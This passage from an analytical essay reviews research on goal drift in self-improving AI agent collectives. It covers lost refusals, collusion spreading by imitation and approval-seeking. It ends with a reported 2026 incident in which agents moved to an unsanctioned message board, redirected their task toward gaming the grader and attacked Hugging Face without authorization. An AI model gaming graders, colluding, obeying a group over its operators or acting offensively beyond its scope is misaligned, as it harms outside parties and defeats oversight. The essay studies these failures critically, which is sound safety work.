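The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an isolated collective would find it impossible to keep a protective goal. The collective could deliberately rehearse rare disasters. It could also keep some old members unchanged and use them to check the rest. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that every agent retrains in every round. The argument does identify a plausible way for a collective to lose a goal by accident while modifying itself, and greater intelligence alone would not remove that risk.

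Wang and colleagues illustrate their claim with conversations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrine. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan and called the exercise academic or hypothetical.

These cases are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues chose them by hand and don't say how many conversations went differently. Agents that join a joke religion may only be playing along. The theorem also applies to closed groups that retrain on their own output, whereas these cases are conversations on a site that Wang and colleagues call "open-ended" in one place and "closed" in another.

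Their experiments are more informative. These put Qwen3-8B, a small model, through 20 rounds of self-improvement in two ways. In one, an agent that wrote questions and an agent that answered them trained each other, which changed their weights. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then tried to trick the agents into answering 50 harmful requests.

In the version that changed the weights, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the memory version, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. The starting score of 3.6 means the tricks already worked well, so the experiment shows a weak safeguard becoming weaker. No version included outside correction, so we can't tell whether correction would have stopped the decline.

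Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline in a wider range of models, though mostly in single agents. Models that wrote their own training tasks became less safe in every case tested. For two of them, the researchers measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training and saw it fall gradually as the models modified themselves. Nobody was trying to make these models harmful, and most of the tasks were ordinary coding or planning.

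### Memory and imitation

Memory alone can make an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent save lessons from ordinary programming work over three rounds, without changing its weights. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In another test, the researchers gave leading models, including GPT-5, records of past cases showing what the agent had done and what feedback it had received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the models repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even though it was bad for the person they were now dealing with. In one case, an agent with a record of successfully reassuring patients told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. An agent that learns from approval can thus come to pursue approval instead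 of the welfare it was supposed to indicate. The researchers wrote the records to create such conflicts, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure how often these conflicts arise naturally.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how experience overrides training. In one experiment, agents solved maths problems either directly, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points, so the tool was worth using on hard problems if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Han and colleagues trained some agents to use the tool, then gave them a series of easy problems that didn't need it.

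After five rounds, one of the trained versions had cut its use of the tool on hard problems from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent. Its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent, below the 50.3 per cent of the version without the extra training. A collective that went years without an emergency might similarly lose habits that humans would need it to have when one came. But this result concerns a working habit, and an agent that valued human welfare for its own sake might take more care to keep the habits that served that welfare.

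Han and colleagues also tested how a forbidden strategy spreads among eight agents. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude, and afterwards it saw what all the others had done. Collusion worked only if enough agents joined. In one version, successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed colluders multiplied it by 0.8, and everyone else kept what they had. If q is the chance that enough others will join, colluding pays on average when

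1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1, or equivalently q > 0.5

One visible success can make colluding attractive to agents that had held back. When collusion needed four agents, 76.8 per cent of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1 per cent with one method and 35.7 per cent with another, but the rates rose again over the rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

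For a collective, the equivalent would be members discovering that they can gain by neglecting humans if enough others do the same. Neglect would then spread by imitation, which, unlike natural selection, doesn't require some members to grow faster than others.

The collusion experiment may make serious values seem easier to override than they are. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agents were choosing whether to share information or keep it, and their quoted reasoning is about risk, not about whether sharing is wrong. Training had given them a tendency not to collude, but they may have had no goal that collusion would have damaged. The experiment can't show how well a strong final goal would withstand the same temptation.

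### Groups that kept or corrected their values

Collusion didn't always spread. When it needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the collusion rate fell, often to nearly zero by the third round. This is encouraging for a collective in which no small group can gain from harming humans. However, the agents stopped because colluding didn't benefit them, so the result is evidence for deterrence rather than for a lasting goal.

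A bargaining experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to testing whether agents keep a goal. Eight agents negotiated over a number for six rounds. Some were assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it, and an agent broke its role if it proposed a change in the wrong direction or no change at all. Untrained agents broke their roles more often as the rounds went on. Agents trained to keep their roles rarely broke them in any round, even though they received the same kinds of arguments and feedback.

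Lopsided groups had more violations than balanced ones, and agents in a small minority were more likely to give way. If only a few members want to protect weaker agents, the others might therefore talk them out of that goal before any vote. Training seems to help, but the agents only negotiated over a number for six rounds, which is a weak test of whether they would keep a goal. They also couldn't change their own training.

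An agent's memories can also make it safer. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on an agent that used the web. Memories of completing ordinary tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing made it less likely to, but also made it turn down legitimate requests. A collective might keep records of times when it rightly gave something up to protect humans, provided the records didn't make it too cautious to help them.

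Pu and colleagues also describe a method by Zheng and colleagues that uses safety to choose each model's successor. In each round, it selects the candidate whose safety improved most, considering only those that still answer harmless requests and follow instructions well enough. It compares these two abilities with the original model's as well as the previous version's. Four models went through one to three rounds, which is too few to show what would happen over hundreds.

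Fixed reference points also matter for the tests. Pu and colleagues describe a third experiment, in which a system improved its skills and its own evaluator together. Once the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of the evaluator's measures passed almost every case. This supports the advice to keep a standard that redesigns can't change, although the evidence comes from one measure in one system.

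*SAHOO* (2026) is the study that most directly follows alignment through repeated self-improvement. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues put Qwen3-8B through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. Its scores rose by 18.3 per cent in coding and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, with no rule violations in either. On questions that tested truthfulness, its scores rose by only 3.8 per cent and there were 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

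Sahoo and colleagues also calculated a "goal drift index", which averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, below their limit of 0.44. This is weak evidence that a system can keep its goal, because the low average is partly a result of the procedure, which stopped work on a task whenever the index passed the limit. The index measures changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistics of the model's texts, and a model could change its goal but keep its style, or the reverse. The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled down as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

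*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift in groups of agents cuts the rate of successful tasks from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, but these figures come from a simulation of how such agents might behave. They depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they can't confirm that real groups drift.

Pu and colleagues conclude that there is still limited evidence about systems that revise their own method of improvement and then use the revised method. A self-improving collective would do this constantly. Present experiments therefore provide little information about the stage at which the theoretical limits on checking successors would matter most.

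### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems came to share an aim that nobody had given them. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they could then pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

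OpenAI had mistakenly given some of the agents an impossible task. The idea spread through the group that the aim was instead to find out what the automated grader would accept. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, as part of that research. OpenAI's report, quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, calls this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

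The incident illustrates how a goal's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The agents understood "Pass the test" differently from the people who set it, and the new meaning spread through messages, without any redesign. A collective told to keep humans well could likewise come to agree that its task was to score well on whatever measured their welfare.

Investigators counted 688 agents that joined the attack, according to a Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but nearly all of them took part anyway. They evidently understood the limit but gave it too little weight to stop them. A few agents refused, so agents in the same situation could decide differently, but their refusals didn't prevent the attack. Some of the other 500 or so agents on the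 message board may never have had the opportunity to join, so they didn't necessarily refuse.

Some agents also put the group's aim above their own success. Mother Jones reports that one wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. Bostrom expected software agents to accept such losses if their goals survived in others. The attack went on for several days, so a group can hold a shared aim for at least that long even when it requires sacrifices from members. A protective goal would need the same kind of commitment, but this group's aim was one its operators had never intended.

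The evidence about motives is indirect. Greenblatt and two colleagues had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and let them examine only one week of the two-month episode. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the messages. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, called its analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. The team noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected any. Investigators already need help from similar agents to check a large group of agents, even before any of them is superintelligent.

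An agent's messages may also not reflect its goals. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR had already called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. METR had documented 44 earlier cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Until such investigations are done, it will be hard to tell whether the agents in July had a lasting goal of satisfying graders or had only persuaded one another to pursue it. A lasting goal could reappear in other tasks and in successor agents, while a goal that existed only in the messages might disappear with them.
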